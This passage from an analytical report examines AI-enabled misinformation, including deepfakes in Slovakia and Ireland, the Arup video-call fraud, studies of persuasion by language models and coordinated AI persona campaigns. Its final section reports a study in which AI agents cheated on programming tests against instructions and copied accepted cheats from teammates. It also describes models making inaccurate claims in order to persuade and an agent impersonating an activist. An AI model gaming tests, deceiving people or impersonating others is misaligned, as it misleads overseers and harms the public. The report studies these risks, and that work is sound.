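| First known post | 22 May 2023, by 10:06 a.m. | 28 September 2023, two days before the vote | Night of 21–22 October 2025, two days before the vote |
| Peak of spread | Probably soon after 10:06 a.m. | Unknown | Unknown |
| First public correction | One sharer's retraction after 11 minutes, then an official denial just before 10:30 a.m. | Almost immediate denials by both people | The candidate's denial, hour unknown |
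| Known audience | Unknown | About 130,000 on Facebook and Instagram | Almost 30,000 views on Facebook |
| Measured harm | A brief dip of up to 0.3% in US share prices | None established | None established |

The Pentagon image showed black smoke beside a building that didn't look much like the Pentagon. A Twitter account called @Deltaone shared it at 10:06 a.m. (The Independent, *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*). The Dow Jones index fell by about 80 points in the next four minutes and had fully recovered by 10:13 (NBC Palm Springs, *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon, causing confusion*, 2023). The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, about 15 minutes after the index had recovered (PolitiFact).

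Even a label applied very quickly would have come too late for the market. A tweet posted at 10:06 with a half-life of 80 minutes would have had only about 6% of its views by 10:13, so most people who saw the image probably saw it after share prices had recovered. Traders may have checked the story themselves, since no official correction can explain the recovery.

The harm was also smaller than some reports suggest. The S&P 500 index dropped by about 0.3%, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. But WSB-TV reproduced a market newsletter's claim that the index fell 30 points, causing a "$500 billion market cap swing". With the index near 4,200, 30 points would have been about 0.7%. Even a $500 billion fall in market value wouldn't have been a loss of that size, because it lasted only a few minutes. People who sold at the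 bottom lost money to the people who bought from them.

In the Slovak case, the correction was fast but had trouble reaching voters. The fake recording appeared to capture Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, discussing election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both immediately denied that the conversation took place (International Press Institute). But the recording appeared during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent (Vumetric, *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, 2023). Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time covered fake video but not fake audio, so even a perfect detector would not have led to removal under that policy.

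A fact-checker at the news agency AFP concluded that more than 100,000 people had seen the recording on Facebook and at least another 30,000 on Instagram, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. It also circulated with a transcript by chain email, where a platform's label would not appear.

Slowing the spread of a fake recording can be especially useful before a deadline such as an election, because people who hear it after voting can't change their vote. Suppose a recording appears 48 hours before an election and reaches half of its remaining audience every 24 hours. About 75% of its audience will hear it in time to vote. If a forwarding limit doubles the 24 hours to 48, only 50% will, even if the recording eventually reaches just as many people.

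Robert Fico's party won the election, and some commentators credited the recording. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative because data are limited. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute the simple story that a deepfake swung the election and point to other factors that had made Slovak voters susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation.

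The margin of victory also makes a decisive effect unlikely. Fico's party finished nearly 150,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. To create that gap by itself, the recording would have had to make about 75,000 people switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's, which is more than half of its known audience on Facebook and Instagram. But nobody counted the people who heard it through email and other channels, so this comparison can't rule out a decisive effect.

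The Irish video imitated a news bulletin by the public broadcaster RTÉ and showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Osborne reports almost 30,000 views in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*. That is about 150 views per share, so much of the audience may have come from Facebook's recommendations or a few accounts with large followings. Limiting resharing might have made little difference.

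People outside Meta seem to have prompted the removal. The Irish Times reports that Meta acted after a newspaper contacted it, and the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* mentions concerns raised by the Electoral Commission. Earlier fakes from the same account, "RTÉ News AI", had stayed up for days (The Irish Post). Removing the account after one of those could have prevented the withdrawal video from appearing there.

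Connolly won by a landslide, and turnout was 1.9 percentage points higher than in the previous presidential election (International IDEA). Some supporters may still have stayed at home because they believed the video.

### What famous cases can't establish

The Pentagon image alone shows that an official denial within half an hour isn't always fast enough. But we can't tell from a few cases how often such harm occurs or how much of it a faster response would usually prevent, because nobody can observe the same election or trading day without the fake.

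The sample is also biased toward well-known incidents. Meta said that it typically removes deepfakes within seconds, according to The Irish Post. If a platform removed 990 of 1,000 fakes within seconds and took 12 hours to remove the other ten, newspapers would probably write only about those ten, and the typical delay would look like 12 hours. The Irish case therefore neither supports nor disproves Meta's statement.

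Journalists are more likely to notice a fake that appears just before an election or moves a market, so a few minutes or hours are probably decisive less often than famous cases suggest. However, the most successful fakes may be missing from the record because nobody has exposed them.

### A fraud with an audience of one

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues (Fortune (2024)). The other participants were deepfakes made from public video and audio recordings, according to police statements reported by Business Insider.

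Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million (South China Morning Post). The fraud was discovered when the employee contacted headquarters. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

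The loss did not require anyone to share the video, so a forwarding limit, a label on a post or a Community Note could not have prevented it. In the harm formula, N was 1 and d was $25.6 million. Three other delays affected the loss.

The first was the time the employee took to verify the caller. The employee had doubts from the start, and could have exposed the fraud before any money left by calling the chief financial officer on a number already in the company's records. This check doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is, whereas deepfake detectors often miss the output of new generators.

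If the transfers were spread evenly over seven days, the company lost about $3.7 million a day, so a call to headquarters at the end of the first day would still have saved about $22 million.

The second delay is the time a company or bank holds a payment before releasing it. With a two-day hold, the payments from the last two days, about $7.3 million, would still have been waiting when the employee discovered the fraud. A one-week hold could have saved nearly all the money, but few businesses could wait that long for every payment. Companies could reserve long holds for large payments to new accounts and use the time to have a second person check the request.

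Once the money has left, how much can be recovered depends on how fast the bank recalls it and how fast the thieves move it on. The formula for a post's remaining share also applies here. In a hypothetical case where thieves move half of the remaining money every six hours, a recall after two hours can recover up to 79% of a transfer, and a recall after a day only about 6%. According to Business Insider, no one had been arrested by May 2024.

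In this kind of fraud, spreading a warning faster can help protect the next target. Hong Kong police said they had not previously encountered a fake video conference in such a scheme, so the employee had little reason to expect one.

### Persuasion through private conversation

Fraudsters had to stage a call for one valuable target. A conversational AI system can talk to thousands of people at once, so influencing each of them even slightly can be worthwhile.

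*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models persuade people in conversation. The researchers assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to accept a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's.

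Conversations with a model were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The most effective strategy was to give people many facts and a lot of evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a small open model with a system that picked the most persuasive replies raised its effect from about six points to nine, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. An operator therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI.

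Greater persuasiveness generally came with lower accuracy. Overall, the models made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (about 0.9 claims) were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, they averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (about 6.6 claims) were inaccurate.

The inaccuracies may be a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Removing every false claim might therefore leave much of the persuasion intact.

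In later experiments, AI was more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. They also raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers who had collected for it before.

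Speed was part of this advantage. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. A messaging service could impose similar limits on automated accounts, although the experiment can't separate the effect of slower replies from that of shorter ones.

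Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Private conversations also lack the sceptical readers who can warn others on a public post.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A false belief formed the day before a vote could therefore do more damage than one formed a year earlier, unless the AI keeps talking to the voter.

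These experiments showed persuasion under favourable conditions, because the researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, many people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss politics. A conversation that is 41% more persuasive than a message has a greater total effect only if the number of people who take part is more than 71% of the number who would read the message. For most political campaigns, finding willing listeners is probably harder than persuading them.

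### Coordinated AI personas

AI accounts can also influence people without holding long conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals and adapt to people's reactions. Such a swarm would need little human supervision and could work across several platforms.

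Their central concern is fabricated consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 50 apparently independent members of a local forum express doubts about an election office, a reader may take the doubts seriously even if no single post is persuasive. The posts may contain only opinions, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The deception is the false impression that 50 separate people wrote them.

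Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter gives reason for caution about the likely effect of AI-run campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome some limits of human-run campaigns, for example by testing many versions of a message and quickly repeating the most successful. This forecast depends on platforms continuing to reward coordinated activity.

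In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy while AI provides volume, translation and support for the personas.

The campaigns that AI companies have caught fit this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but saw little sign that real readers engaged with most of the material it found. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that typical social media posts promoting a fake think tank received few views, although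 the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Producing content is evidently easier than finding an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them was an important reason. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

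One operation, which Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, came closer to private persuasion. An AI agent impersonated a real activist on Telegram. It copied his style from about 8,400 of his posts, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. Because the contacts already knew the activist, the operators didn't have to get strangers to talk. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

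These reports can't show how common or effective AI campaigns are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a company can describe only the operations it has found. Anthropic also stopped some operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't prove that the methods were weak. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers can avoid monitoring by AI companies.

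### Why detection has to find accounts and patterns

Checking messages one by one works badly against a campaign that sends many different private messages. Suppose 1,000 AI accounts each send 100 of them, spread evenly over 60 days. Each message has one reader, so a label that arrives an hour after the message is read prevents nothing. But if the platform finds and removes the whole network on the tenth day, it prevents about 83% of the messages.

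For a campaign, the detection delay should be compared with how long the campaign lasts instead of the half-life of a single post. Ten days would be far too slow for a viral tweet but could be fast enough for a campaign. Detection will help less if the operators return with new accounts. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

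Individual posts may also contain too little evidence to show that they are deceptive. An article on one of the 70 fake news sites could have passed for ordinary local journalism. Connections between the sites exposed the network. The operators had registered the domains within a ten-week period and hosted the sites on shared infrastructure, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

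Researchers look for links between accounts, such as identical text, matching posting times and repeated promotion of the same hashtags or web addresses. These signals still expose many campaigns because the campaigns are crude. *Israel-Hamas War on X (2026)* found coordinated accounts that relied on concentrated retweeting and copied text. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential (2026)* examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X over almost two years and found mostly unsophisticated commercial activity.

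Language models can word every message differently, which makes the simplest detection signals easier to avoid. *TeleTwin (2026)* cites evidence of botnets that already use language models, and a simulation in which older bot detectors became less accurate against accounts that use them. Detectors may therefore need to rely more on what accounts do than on what they write. *Beyond Content (2026)* uses each account's sequence of public actions to distinguish Russian troll accounts on Reddit from ordinary users.

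Looking for patterns also creates false alarms. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of sharing the same link within a minute of each other on any given day. The chance that they do so on five particular days in a row is one in ten billion. But a platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so about 50 unrelated pairs would match by chance and could look coordinated. Real accounts also react to the same news, which makes coincidences more common than in this example.

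Schroeder and colleagues prefer to target inauthentic coordination because a platform can do so without deciding which opinions are true. But genuine protest movements also coordinate, and a platform could easily mistake them for a swarm. The researchers expect operators to adapt by imitating real movements, so the practical aim is to make campaigns more expensive and easier to expose.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

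AI agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments tested whether catching bad behaviour stops it from spreading, though the behaviour was cheating on programming tasks rather than deceiving the public.

Each agent had to write code that would be checked by several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

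Agents in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The result varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. This was probably because the record still showed them code that passed the faulty test. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might help more than labelling it, though the study didn't test this.

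Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work carried an "accepted" label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, keeping the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did after the same warning when the record already marked it as accepted.

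Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results can't show how often such cheating starts in real use, or whether agents would copy other kinds of deception as readily. The cheating also didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on their second problem.
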